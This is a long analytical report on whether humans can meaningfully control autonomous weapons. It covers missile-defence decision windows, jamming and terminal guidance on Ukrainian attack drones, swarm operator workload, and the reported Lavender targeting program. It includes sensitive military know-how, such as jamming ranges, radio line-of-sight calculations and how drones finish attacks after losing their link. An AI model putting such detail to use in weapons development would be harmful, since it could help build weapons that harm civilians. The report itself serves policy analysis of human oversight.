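In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule if a mission required doing so, but would have to notify Congress. The rule would exclude defensive systems that could not tolerate any delay.

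A missile at 600 metres per second covers 3 kilometres in five seconds, so in the example above, the radar would have to detect it at 9.8 kilometres to leave a five-second window. An operator could probably use that time to check one fact prepared in advance, such as whether the track is inside a corridor for friendly aircraft. It would not be long enough to ask another unit what it sees, which the Tornado's attackers needed to do.

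The evidence for the figure is indirect. ARI says that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and that extra time still helps them considerably up to about seven seconds. It cites a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars take in the traffic and a study comparing aids for telling friend from enemy in combat. Unlike a driver, who can see the cars directly, a Patriot operator sees a symbol that may be wrong. The studies make it plausible that two seconds is too little but do not establish that five is enough for air defence.

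ARI's use of the Patriot cases is weaker. It says the operator in the Tornado shootdown had less than ten seconds and cites Hawley's *Patriot Wars*, which contains no such figure. The British inquiry estimated about one minute. ARI also argues that operators cannot process and override a recommendation in ten seconds or less. If so, a five-second minimum would permit many decisions that ARI considers meaningless.

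The rule would probably not have prevented any of the three shootdowns. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about 12 times the minimum time, and the Vincennes crew had nearly 50 times the minimum. The F/A-18 was shot down because an officer misunderstood what his order would do. The rule might also have excluded Patriot as a time-critical defence.

A better argument for the proposal is that it makes autonomy the exception that someone has to justify. For an attack drone that can circle before it strikes, waiting five seconds would make little difference, and a developer would struggle to explain why it could not wait. ARI also acknowledges that time is not enough without training, good displays and a command culture that encourages operators to question the machine.

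The law should specify what happens if the five seconds expire without an answer. If the weapon then fires, the operator is only on the loop. The law should also define "time-critical", perhaps by exempting a system only if its measured decision window is under five seconds. Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised defensive weapons without setting such a threshold.

Judging by Patriot's history, a vague requirement would probably achieve little. Patriot operated for years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody clearly defined, and in Hawley's experience, officials were satisfied with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". Testers could at least measure whether a system meets a numerical requirement.

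### Documenting a claim that there is no time

An operator who has little time once a missile appears can still make decisions before the attack. The operator can choose a mode in which the system acts alone against ballistic missiles but waits for approval against anything that could be an aircraft, and can set zones where it must not fire. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, although an enemy who learned of a corridor could use it too. Hold-fire rules can keep launchers on standby until intelligence warns of an attack, and commanders can narrow the classification criteria to the weapons an enemy is known to have.

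Operators can make such decisions well only if they know what the system will do next. The standby rule of 2003 failed because the tactical director did not know, or forgot, that a "ready" order would make the system fire in automatic mode. Operators therefore need a display that shows the current mode and warns them what an order will do.

The table uses the speeds and times from the worked example to show how the developers of an invented short-range missile battery might document their claim. The other figures are also invented.

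| What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Decision window | 2 seconds for a missile at 600 m/s, if the radar first detects it at 8 km, its worst result in trials among hills |
| Time operators need | 9 seconds for the slowest of 20 trained operators, with friendly aircraft mixed in among the missiles |
| Targets the claim covers | Only tracks faster than 350 m/s; slower ones leave at least 9 seconds, so the battery waits for approval |
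| Ways to lengthen the window | A radar on a nearby hill detects missiles at 15 km and leaves almost 14 seconds, so the battery acts alone only when that radar is out of service |
| Decisions made in advance | The base commander authorises automatic mode for two hours at a time, and nobody may fire into the landing corridor |
| Enforcement | A separate unit running ordinary code blocks any launch into the corridor |
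| Chance to stop a missile in flight | 3 seconds at most, too short to count as a safeguard |

The developers would start by claiming that no operator could ever react in time, and end by claiming this only for fast missiles when one radar is out of service. They should also not claim that setting a corridor in advance is enough to move the firing function out of SCC 1, because an officer who sets it hours before an attack cannot intervene when the classifier makes a mistake. The separate unit may justify SCC 2 for accidents inside the corridor, provided it does not depend on the classifier, but it does not protect a friendly aircraft that has strayed outside.

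Tests should cover the system's settings as well as its firing. Testers could have crews give every permitted order in every mode and predict each result beforehand. If an officer orders "ready" in a simulator and is surprised by a launch, the developers can still change the switch.

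## Drones in Ukraine: can an operator stay connected?

In Ukraine, a drone pilot may have time to choose a target but lose the radio link before the drone reaches it. Many attack drones there are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. In most of these attacks, the drone flies into the target and explodes. Makers of guidance software argue that the link fails so often in the last seconds that the drone has to finish the attack by itself.

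### Why the link fails near the target

A jammer cuts a drone's link by transmitting a stronger signal on the same frequencies. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that draws on dozens of interviews, reports that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers. These cover a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, so a drone attacking the equipment at 25 metres per second would be out of contact for its last 8 to 12 seconds. Larger jammers disrupt much wider areas, and Ukraine's own jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones.

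Terrain can break the link even if nobody is jamming it. Radio control needs a fairly clear line between the two antennas, and over flat ground the greatest possible distance in kilometres is roughly

d = 4.1(√h<sub>1</sub> + √h<sub>2</sub>)

where h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> are the heights of the antennas in metres. Suppose the pilot's antenna is 4 metres high and the target is 30 kilometres away. The pilot loses contact when the drone descends below about 28 metres, just as it closes on the target. Hills, trees and buildings break the link sooner. A second drone can relay the signal from higher up, but crews do not always have one.

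A steep dive can also break a drone's satellite link. The Hornet, a medium-range strike drone, communicates through Starlink, and its antenna sometimes points away from the satellites during such dives, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, a Ukrainian summary of a Business Insider report. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that operators often lose the signal before impact, but he gave no figure.

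A working link may also be too slow. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds, during which a truck moving at 40 kilometres per hour travels 22 to 33 metres, so the pilot is steering towards a place the truck has already left. This delay is a good reason for some automatic steering, but it is unrelated to jamming, and a developer should make that case separately.

### From target lock to impact

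Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone on its final approach to a target the pilot has picked. One widely used system, the VGI-9, works as follows:

1. Before the flight, the pilot enters a PIN code, so that an enemy who captures the drone cannot use its targeting function.
2. The pilot flies towards the target area and watches a reading of signal strength against noise. A reading near or below zero means that jamming is disrupting the link.
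3. If there is jamming on the way, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds the drone's altitude, speed and direction until it is through.
4. The pilot finds the target in an enlarged part of the picture and locks the software onto it.
5. The software steers the drone to the target. The pilot can still make small adjustments while the link lasts, and the drone continues without them when the link fails.

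The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module with a camera and a small computer that does much the same for $50 to $100. When the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target. One algorithm then follows the target's movement, and another flies the drone. A neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. Simpler software follows a patch of pixels and can lose a truck that drives into shadow. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the company's founder, said in the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that his network can still recognise the truck there.

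Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* reports that Russian forces intercepted the video feed of a Ukrainian drone that locked onto a target and continued after losing its signal. This is some evidence that such guidance works. Russia has similar weapons. The Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet* reports that the developers of Russia's Tyuvik drone say it strikes by itself after an operator has chosen the target.

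### What the software decides after the link drops

By the time the link drops, the pilot has chosen which truck on the screen to hit and decided that it is a military target and that the attack is worth the risk to anyone nearby. The software still has to locate that truck as it moves. This is mostly steering, but the software can make a serious mistake by following the wrong truck when two similar ones pass each other. A pilot with a working link might see the red square jump to the wrong truck, but nobody can see this after the link fails.

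The truck might also disappear under a bridge. The drone could then fly on to the last place it saw the truck, look for the same truck, or accept any truck it finds. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* presents automatic "target reacquisition" as a way to continue after jamming. Finding the same truck again carries out the pilot's decision, but accepting a different one is a new decision, and the drone would then no longer be a semi-autonomous weapon system under Directive 3000.09. Developers can reduce the risk of the drone accepting a different truck by limiting the search to a few seconds and to the area the truck could have reached.

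Stopping the attack is harder still. CSIS does not describe any way for the VGI-9 to break off an attack without the pilot, so if a bus pulled up beside the truck after the link failed, the drone would presumably continue the attack.

Locking on from farther away lets the drone cross a wider jammed area, but it increases the risk because bystanders have more time to arrive. According to CSIS, recognition software could once lock on from about 300 metres but now averages 1 kilometre in combat, and can reach 2 kilometres in good conditions. At 25 metres per second, the drone would take 12, 40 and 80 seconds to cover these distances. A pilot who expects jamming within 300 metres of the target should therefore lock on just outside that area, even if the software can lock on from much farther away.

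The guidance function's safety category can also change during the flight. While the link works, the function might be in SCC 2, provided the pilot can cancel the attack in time. The small adjustments that the VGI-9 allows may not be enough to cancel it. Once the link fails, nothing can intervene, and the function is in SCC 1. Developers should claim SCC 1, since they built the function for flights on which the link fails.

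### How much guidance improves hit rates

Most published figures come from companies that sell guidance or from soldiers' estimates. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) gives Azhnyuk's results from one brigade and a separate figure for TFL-1, The Fourth Law's module.

| Who gave the figure | Without guidance | With guidance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line operators, in CSIS | 10–15% for most missions; 30–50% for very skilled pilots | No figure | Interviews |
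| Military and company sources, in CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviews |
| Azhnyuk, in the Kyiv Independent | 20% | 80% | Preliminary results from one brigade |
| Claim for the TFL-1, in DroneXL | No figure | Success 2 to 5 times as likely | No trial described |

None of these figures comes from a controlled trial. A brigade that receives a new module may give it to its best crews or try it on easier targets. The figures also depend on what counts as a hit. CSIS says that current systems will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily where it is vulnerable, so some of the tanks in the 80% may still be able to fight.

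CSIS summarizes its figures by saying that success becomes "three to four times more likely". That fits a rise from 20% to 70 or 80%, but a rise from 10% would make success seven or eight times more likely. The study also reports that units often need only one or two guided drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is consistent with the percentages, but it may be based on the same people's impressions.

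Soldiers disagree about how well the software works. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex says in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* that he had "absolutely no way" of hitting one tank without the software. Bohdan, a pilot in another brigade, told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting software his unit had tested was "still raw, unfinished tech" and did badly against vehicles on uneven ground. The VGI-9 can supposedly hit targets moving at 80 kilometres per hour. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

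Guidance probably helps a lot, since so many people with different interests say it does. But the gain does not measure the effect of jamming. Very skilled pilots succeed several times as often as most others, so some of the gain probably comes from software that steers better than a novice, and some from avoiding the signal delay. A developer who cites jamming as the reason for autonomy has to show how many misses followed a lost link.

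### Keeping the pilot with a fibre-optic cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it. The cable carries the video and the pilot's commands, so neither radio jammers nor hills can block the link. The U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* calls disruption of control "negligible". The commander of a Ukrainian drone team told the Kyiv Independent that these drones are especially good for flying into hangars and forests.

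The pilot can therefore watch the target until impact and turn away if a bus arrives. But the cable has costs:

- **Range:** UNITED24 Media's *Can fiber optic drones be stopped* lists drones with ranges of 5, 10 and 20 kilometres, and up to 40 or 50. Ukraine's chief commander, Oleksandr Syrskyi, confirmed a "kill range" of 20 kilometres, according to News Sniffer's *‘They cannot be jammed’*.
- **Weight:** a longer cable needs a bigger reel, which leaves less weight for the warhead. If a drone can lift 3 kilograms and its reel weighs 2, only 1 kilogram is left for explosives. A larger frame can carry more.
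- **Damage:** the cable can snag or break during flight. The U.S. Army seems to think that people have exaggerated the problems of weight and tangling.
- **Handling:** the drones are slower than ordinary FPVs and harder to fly, and they do badly in extreme weather.

Both sides have built fibre-optic drones anyway. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) believes that Russia developed them alongside machine vision so that it would not have to wait for the software to mature. Viktor Zubenko, the head of the drone company Technohawk, told The Moscow Times (2025), in an article about fibre-optic drones, that Ukrainian drones hit their targets 80% of the time. This is another claim from a manufacturer, and it is unclear whether he meant only the fibre-optic ones. If he did, fibre-optic drones would match the best hit rates given for terminal guidance and keep the pilot in control.

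A developer cannot claim that jamming rules out a pilot if the target is 10 kilometres away and a cable would reach it. The claim is stronger if the target is 60 kilometres away, the mission needs a heavy warhead, or the cable reel makes the drone too slow. A low price may be a good reason to buy the software, but it does not show that the drone needs to act alone.

An operator can sometimes control a drone even at very long range. Ukraine's Lyutyi drone attacks refineries deep inside Russia, and one operator described a target more than 1,250 kilometres away. According to CSIS, an operator still controls most of the final approach, though officials would not explain how the drone stays in contact.

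Developers can also let the operator choose the target much earlier. In a test that the Kyiv Independent describes, a V-BAT reconnaissance drone photographed a parked car from every angle. The operators then transferred the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which flew to find the car. This could extend terminal guidance to 100 kilometres or more without letting the software choose the target. However, light rain blurred the attack drone's camera, and it flew off course for about 20 minutes before correcting itself. In war, the car might have left by then, or someone might have parked a similar one in its place.

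### Drones that search for their own targets

A drone with terminal guidance attacks the target its pilot chose. Other drones can search an area for a type of target, such as trucks, and choose one themselves. Jamming is a much weaker reason for letting drones choose targets than for terminal guidance, because if the link usually fails in the last 300 metres, the pilot can choose the target before then. The drone has to choose a target itself or give up only if it loses contact before any target is in view.

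The software is also worse at choosing targets than at following them. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that it could distinguish a tank from a person, but not a soldier from a civilian or a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one. A pilot may get this wrong too, but can consider where the people are and what they are doing.

The best-documented attack with a drone that chose its own target killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), Ukrainian investigators concluded that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station. There it chose its exact target, most likely propane tanks, but hit a wall instead.

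Investigators found no antenna on the drones used in these attacks, but found small Nvidia computers with pictures of the terrain for navigation. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that the missing antenna alone proves little, because a drone could also fly a fixed route without one. The computer code is better evidence, since the investigators say it showed which objects the drone had been trained to attack. But the public has only their word for this. Reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the article does not show the one that killed the three civilians. Nvidia confirmed which computer was in the photographs, but not what software it ran.

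If the investigators are right, jamming still does not explain why the software had to choose the target. A propane tank does not move, so the operators could have picked one from a photograph before launch and had the drone home in on it.

The scale of Russian use is uncertain. Three days before the attack, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (Костенко, 2026) relayed a claim by a Ukrainian commentator known as "Flash" that Russia was already using these drones on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza instead reports that, according to Ukraine, Russia has been testing them there since May.

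An earlier Ukrainian test is less well documented. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who runs a drone company, said that around mid-2024 ten drones flew to an area near Chasiv Yar and attacked whatever they found there. The crews had no video and no way to stop the drones. The crews later sent piloted drones to check, and he described the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Channel 24's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* reports that nobody has published video or other direct evidence. Without a recording, even the crews could not know whether the drones had attacked anyone they should have spared.

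Kyiv has not confirmed the test. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that Ukraine's official position is that it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without a person. But Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were testing such systems in Crimea, according to Meduza. No deaths from those attacks are publicly known. A government can test a weapon without fielding it, but the tests can still endanger people in the area.

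Some cases are hard to classify. Ukraine said that some drones that lost contact during its June 2025 raid on Russian air bases followed planned routes and armed their warheads when they detected a target. People had chosen the bases, but perhaps not each aircraft to attack. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) describes the Bumblebee, another drone in Ukrainian service, as able to work with or without a pilot. That could mean it finishes an attack alone or also picks the target.

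By late 2026, Ukrainian drones commonly locked onto a target that an operator had chosen, and some Russian drones did too. Both countries had probably tested drones that choose their own targets, but there was no reliable count of attacks by such drones and no published error rate.

### Using flight records to justify autonomy

A developer should start by recording when the link fails, for how long, and what the pilot could see at the time. In an invented example, a company studies 200 attacks that trained pilots flew without terminal guidance, and finds that the pilot lost the link before impact in 120 of them.

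| When the link failed | Flights | What the drone would need |
|---|---|---|
| On the way, for up to five seconds | 15 | Cruise control |
| In the last 300 metres, until impact | 90 | Terminal guidance, or a cable if one would reach |
| Before the pilot could see a target, with no recovery | 15 | A relay, a target chosen before launch, or a rule to give up |

Only the 90 flights in the second row support the case for terminal guidance. If a fibre-optic drone with a large enough warhead could have reached 60 of those targets, only the other 30 flights support it. The third row offers little justification for a drone that searches for its own targets, because the company would lose at most 15 attacks in 200 by giving up on those flights, and a relay might save some of them.

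The company must also specify what the drone does after it loses contact with its operator. The drone might abort the attack if it loses sight of the truck for more than one second, if another vehicle enters the red square, or if 15 seconds pass without contact. It could then climb to regain the link and, if that fails, disarm the warhead and crash in an empty field chosen beforehand.

An abort rule will sometimes stop a good attack. The company can measure how often by replaying video from test flights, including some in which a bus or a second truck appears. If the rule would have stopped eight of ten wrong attacks and only five of 80 good ones, the company would struggle to justify leaving it out. The rule would not help with events the software can't recognise, such as a driver getting out to surrender. Enemy soldiers could also trigger it by hiding the truck in smoke for a second, so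 the company would need to repeat the tests as their tactics changed.

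## Robot swarms: can one operator watch them all?

Even with enough time to decide and a working link, an operator may have too many vehicles to watch. An army that wanted 5,000 drones in the air around the clock, each with its own operator working an eight-hour shift, would need 15,000 operators, plus people to launch and repair the drones. Developers cite such numbers as a reason for letting drones act alone.

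*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical missions, cites DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, for the figure that military uncrewed aircraft usually have at least one operator each. DARPA's CODE programme tested having one commander supervise several cooperating aircraft, in some trials without communications or satellite navigation. The software company Shield AI predicts that the one-operator-per-drone ratio will disappear permanently, according to RBC-Ukraine.

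The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it shows only that a force can't give every drone its own operator. The force might still have enough people to assign one operator to every 25 drones, and that operator might be able to approve the drones' attacks even if they couldn't steer all 25.

### The fan-out formula

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can handle the fan-out. It depends on two times, which Crandall (2009) defines for uncrewed vehicles. Neglect time is how long a vehicle should keep performing acceptably without its operator. Interaction time is how long the operator needs, on average, to restore or maintain that performance. Then

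fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a drone can fly alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one operator can handle 120 ÷ 20 + 1 = 7 drones. While the operator attends to one, the other six fly by themselves. For one operator to handle 100 drones that each need 20 seconds of attention, each drone must be able to fly alone for 99 × 20 = 1,980 seconds, or 33 minutes.

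Developers can also raise the fan-out without making the drones more autonomous. If a better display meant that each drone needed only 5 seconds of attention, the same operator could handle 25 drones.

The formula gives an upper limit, because the operator in the first example has no spare time. It also assumes that the drones need help one at a time. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that it doesn't account for false alarms. In *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), people directed simulated robots in a search task, and the benefit of adding robots tailed off at about eight, though the number probably depends heavily on the task.

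A drone may have to wait while the operator deals with another drone, works out what this one is doing, or fails to notice that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that counting these waits cut the predicted number of aircraft per operator by up to 67% in a simulation. Failure to notice was the main cause. Even in a highly automated system, where the operator had to deal only with exceptions, the waits cut the number by 36%. In the example of seven drones, a 67% cut would leave two and a 36% cut would leave four.

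A developer should also calculate the fan-out separately for each function. A drone that can fly alone for 33 minutes may find a possible target after two. If a person must approve the attack, the drone needs attention then.

### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA's OFFSET programme tested these ideas outdoors. It began in 2017 with the idea that small infantry units would use large teams of air and ground robots in cities. DARPA's *OFFSET swarms take flight* reports that the programme held six field experiments of increasing difficulty. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied two commanders from one team during the last experiment, at an army training town at Fort Campbell in November 2021. They answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

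The commander wore a virtual reality headset and saw a model of the town with a symbol for each robot. The robots had to search buildings for clues to the location of an important target, then find and secure the target. Printed tags stood for clues, bombs, civilians and hostile fighters. A robot could "neutralise" some of the tags by Bluetooth, and some tags could disable the robot first.

On 16 November, with visitors watching, the commander sent out 74 physical robots in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated ones, and the shift's total reached 103. In the shifts that Adams and colleagues measured, no lone commander appears to have sent out more than 100 physical robots. The team fielded its largest physical swarm, of 140 robots, on 18 November, when two commanders shared the work.

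The researchers measured workload with a microphone, a noise meter, and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. Every five seconds, software turned the readings into a workload score, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. Over 12 shifts, about 3.1% of the scores (377 of 12,181) reached that threshold. Eight of the shifts included at least one such score.

| Period | Scores in overload |
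|---|---|
| All 12 shifts | 3.1% |
| 16 November, while the visitors watched | 16.2% |
| 16 November, after they left | 4.7% |

The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It happened on a windy day when the radio network kept failing and the team was switching to simulated robots. The overload therefore had more to do with equipment failures than with the number of robots, and a developer who tests operators only when everything works would miss this kind of overload.

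There are several reasons not to rely heavily on the 3.1%. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for hours every week. The noise meter malfunctioned on every shift at the training town, and the researchers filled the gaps with simulated values. They also could not track the commanders' eyes inside the headset, so they took the visual workload from an existing model of someone supervising a single aircraft. This is a serious gap because the job is largely visual. Rain also forced four of the 12 shifts into a hotel conference room, where all the robots were simulated.

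### What the commander did not control

The commander mostly gave orders such as "survey this building". Software chose which robots to send, and the robots planned their own routes and tried to free themselves when others blocked their way. Drones with low batteries could swap places with charged ones. The team had also planned much of the mission in advance, in stages that the commander could start.

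Other people also changed batteries, watched for danger on the ground, kept the network running and told the commander which tasks to order next. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) lists five human roles in another OFFSET swarm. In that team, a separate operator, rather than the swarm commander, turned the mission plan into orders for the robots. An army that budgeted for one person per hundred robots based on OFFSET would therefore be short of staff.

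The commanders' work became much harder when they had to deal with individual robots. One commander felt "red lined" when selecting simulated drones by hand from a launch area that also held real ones, where a mistake could have endangered the safety crew. The same commander used the phrase "flying blind" to describe directing robots with position reports that were at least half a minute old.

Most importantly for weapons, the commander did not judge each target. A robot read a printed tag, looked up what it stood for and responded. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises, but it was of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor and the network could not carry enough of them. Adams and colleagues expect that even a few video feeds would add to the workload, and that a less accurate recogniser might too. OFFSET is good evidence that one person can direct a large swarm, but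 it provides little evidence about whether that person could also check its targets.

Another DARPA contest shows why a person might want to check what robots report. Teams sent robots into tunnels and caves to find objects, with one human supervisor per team. One team had planned for very little human involvement, but at the first event its supervisor noticed that robots were sometimes reporting the wrong objects in the wrong places, according to *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021). The supervisor's workload then rose substantially as the fleet grew, until improvements to the display reduced it.

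### Ratios in the trials of 2025 and 2026

Recent military trials have mostly used far fewer vehicles. The US Air Force wants 1,000 Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters, with 500 combat-ready by 2032. In February 2026, one operator on the ground supervised one of these jets, a YFQ-42A, for a four-hour mission, according to *Sidekick autonomy software guides YFQ-42A test mission for CCA program* (Oxford, 2026). ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that in October, an F-22 pilot gave broad tactical orders to a YFQ-44A, which worked out the manoeuvres itself.

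Stassis (2026) reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that several of these aircraft flew in formation for the first time only in November. The aircraft are getting better at coordinating with each other, but a pilot who directs them still has to fly a fighter at the same time. In a company test in October 2025, an F-22 pilot controlled an older drone through a tablet. According to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*, an executive at the drone's maker admitted that managing a tablet while flying and operating weapons is very hard. A later test replaced the tablet with software on the jet.

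Smaller drones have reached higher ratios of vehicles to operators. The British Army spent eight weeks experimenting with eight drones that it commands as a group, according to Dstl, the government's defence research laboratory. Mediafax's *Noul război* explains that one aim of such swarms is to let one operator manage a group. The manufacturer Swarm Aero (2026) says one operator used its software to command a mix of air and sea vehicles at a US Navy exercise. It reports that seven types of platform were connected and that all three live shots hit. Three shots are too few to establish a hit rate, and the company does not report the operator's workload.

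Russia's state defence company, Rostec, claims that one operator can control ten loitering munitions, which circle until they have a target. Soha's *Rostec thử nghiệm công nghệ cho phép 10 drone tấn công* describes how one munition finds a target and sends its coordinates to the others. The operator confirms the target, and the whole group attacks at once.

### Automatic movement, human approval for force

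Rostec's arrangement is one form of compromise between steering every drone and letting the swarm fight alone. In this compromise, drones avoid each other, search and return to base by themselves, but an operator must approve the target before each use of force, and weapons stay locked until then.

This answers most of the argument from numbers, because drones spend far more time flying than attacking. If the operator selects the targets, the drones can also remain semi-autonomous weapon systems under Directive 3000.09. Developers still have to justify the automatic movement, though. Some of the older drones fell out of the sky on the windy day at Fort Campbell.

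Developers also have to define what counts as "each use of force". Rostec's operator sends ten weapons by confirming one target. This takes less of the operator's attention and may be reasonable against a single large target, such as an air-defence battery, but it makes a mistaken approval far more damaging. If the ten munitions spread out over ten trucks, the operator would need to see all ten trucks.

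### When the requests arrive together

Suppose a swarm of 100 drones searches for military trucks, and each drone finds a possible one every 50 minutes. The operator receives two requests a minute on average. At 20 seconds each, these take up 40 seconds of every minute. If the requests arrive at random, the average one waits about 20 seconds before the operator turns to it.

But trucks often travel in convoys. Ten drones might report ten different trucks at the same moment, each in view for 60 seconds. At 20 seconds per truck, the operator could judge only three in time, and the tenth drone would wait 200 seconds for its answer. An operator who tried to answer every request in time would have only six seconds for each, and might start approving them without really looking.

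More operators would help, if they all took requests from the same queue.

| Operators | Trucks judged within 60 seconds | Work for each operator in an average minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 10 | 40 seconds |
| 2 | 6 of 10 | 20 seconds |
| 4 | 10 of 10 | 10 seconds |

Four operators could handle the convoy, but they would have little to do for most of the day, which is how Patriot's crews lost their alertness. The army could give them other work and call them back when the queue grew, but a sudden change in workload may also make them perform worse. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people short clips of simulated drones and asked for the colour of one that vanished. People did worse when the swarm had just grown by eight drones or more. Naming a missing drone's colour is much simpler than judging a target, so the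 result only weakly suggests that operators need a moment to adjust.

Setting priorities can make better use of a limited number of operators. Software might put the trucks that will disappear soonest at the front of the queue and merge reports from several drones that have seen the same truck. But this sorting is another function that can fail. If it merges reports of a truck with reports of the bus beside it, the operator may approve an attack on the bus without having seen it.

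Some requests will still go unanswered, so the developers must decide what the drone does without an answer. If it attacks when the time runs out, seven of the ten attacks could become automatic in a busy minute. If it treats no answer as a refusal, it keeps its weapon locked and continues searching. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) proposes a similar rule for civilian robots that learn to handle objects, in which a robot that needs help pauses while the others keep working. It estimates that ten such robots would occupy one operator 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task, but warns that these averages don't limit how many alerts could arrive at once.

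Refusal by default makes the swarm miss targets, and an enemy could make it miss more by using decoys to fill the queue of requests. As with Patriot, refusal by default suits attack better than defence against missiles. It also doesn't prevent hurried approvals, so developers should limit how many requests an operator sees at once and test operators at the busiest moment they expect.

A shortage of operators is also a weaker justification than a lack of time, because an army can train more operators but cannot slow an incoming missile. Developers who cite staffing should say how many operators they considered and what went wrong with each number. For the invented swarm, four operators per hundred drones would be enough to judge the whole convoy. Its developers could cite staffing to justify automatic flight, but they would struggle to justify automatic attack the same way.

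## AI-generated target lists: does the operator's approval catch errors?

Software that proposes people, vehicles or buildings as targets is usually designed from the start to have an operator approve them. A weapon system can qualify as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09 even if that approval takes only a few seconds, but whether the approval makes an attack safer depends on how many of the software's mistakes the operator notices and rejects.

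### Lavender: the officers' account and the army's denial

The best-known example is Lavender, a machine-learning program that Israeli forces reportedly used to pick out suspected militants in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It became public when *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reported that the army had used it to mark tens of thousands of people for assassination with little human oversight. According to *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a later +972 Magazine interview with Abraham, the program rated how likely each of Gaza's more than two million people was to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and the army treated everyone above a certain threshold as a member. Fortune (2024) reports that the ratings ran from 1 to 100 and that the list may have reached 37,000 names at one point.

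An army can get a longer list from such a program by lowering the threshold, but the people this adds have the lowest confidence scores on the list. Abraham calls the threshold arbitrary.

Ynetnews reports that the army approved extensive use of Lavender after its intelligence staff checked a random sample of the program's predictions and concluded that 90% were right. With 10% wrong, a list of 37,000 people would have contained 3,700 mistakes. But the figure depends on what the staff counted as a mistake. According to Longreads (2024), which quotes Abraham's article, Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups. If the staff counted some of these people as correct, more than 10% of those on the list were not fighters. The 90% figure would also not hold for a later list with a lower threshold.

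The review was reportedly brief. One officer told Abraham that he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure the target was a man. The army did not require anyone to examine the raw intelligence. A woman's name presumably meant that the program had made a mistake, since the army did not expect to find women in the military wings. But this check could not detect when the program had wrongly marked a man.

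At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Spending half an hour on each name would take 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts could complete in 23 eight-hour days. The people on the list might move in that time, and the army wanted targets at once. Still, the army had much more room to lengthen its reviews than a Patriot crew facing an incoming missile.

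Abraham's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and helped generate targets with AI, according to the copy of his article on iSideWith. He didn't name them, and Fortune could not verify their account. Abraham says he needs at least three sources for a serious claim that rests on testimony alone. He also says his investigations aim to expose war crimes. Six officers' accounts reasonably support the claim that the army used the program widely with little review, but the 20-second figure comes from one officer describing his own habit and is not a measured average.

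The Israeli military, the IDF, denied the main claims in a statement to the Guardian. It said it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is a terrorist, and that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The IDF also said that the database is not a list of people the army may attack, and that army directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

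This dispute is partly about wording, since a database can hold scores that a program calculated. But the officers and the IDF contradict each other on whether any program predicted who was a militant. The directives also show only what analysts were supposed to do. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

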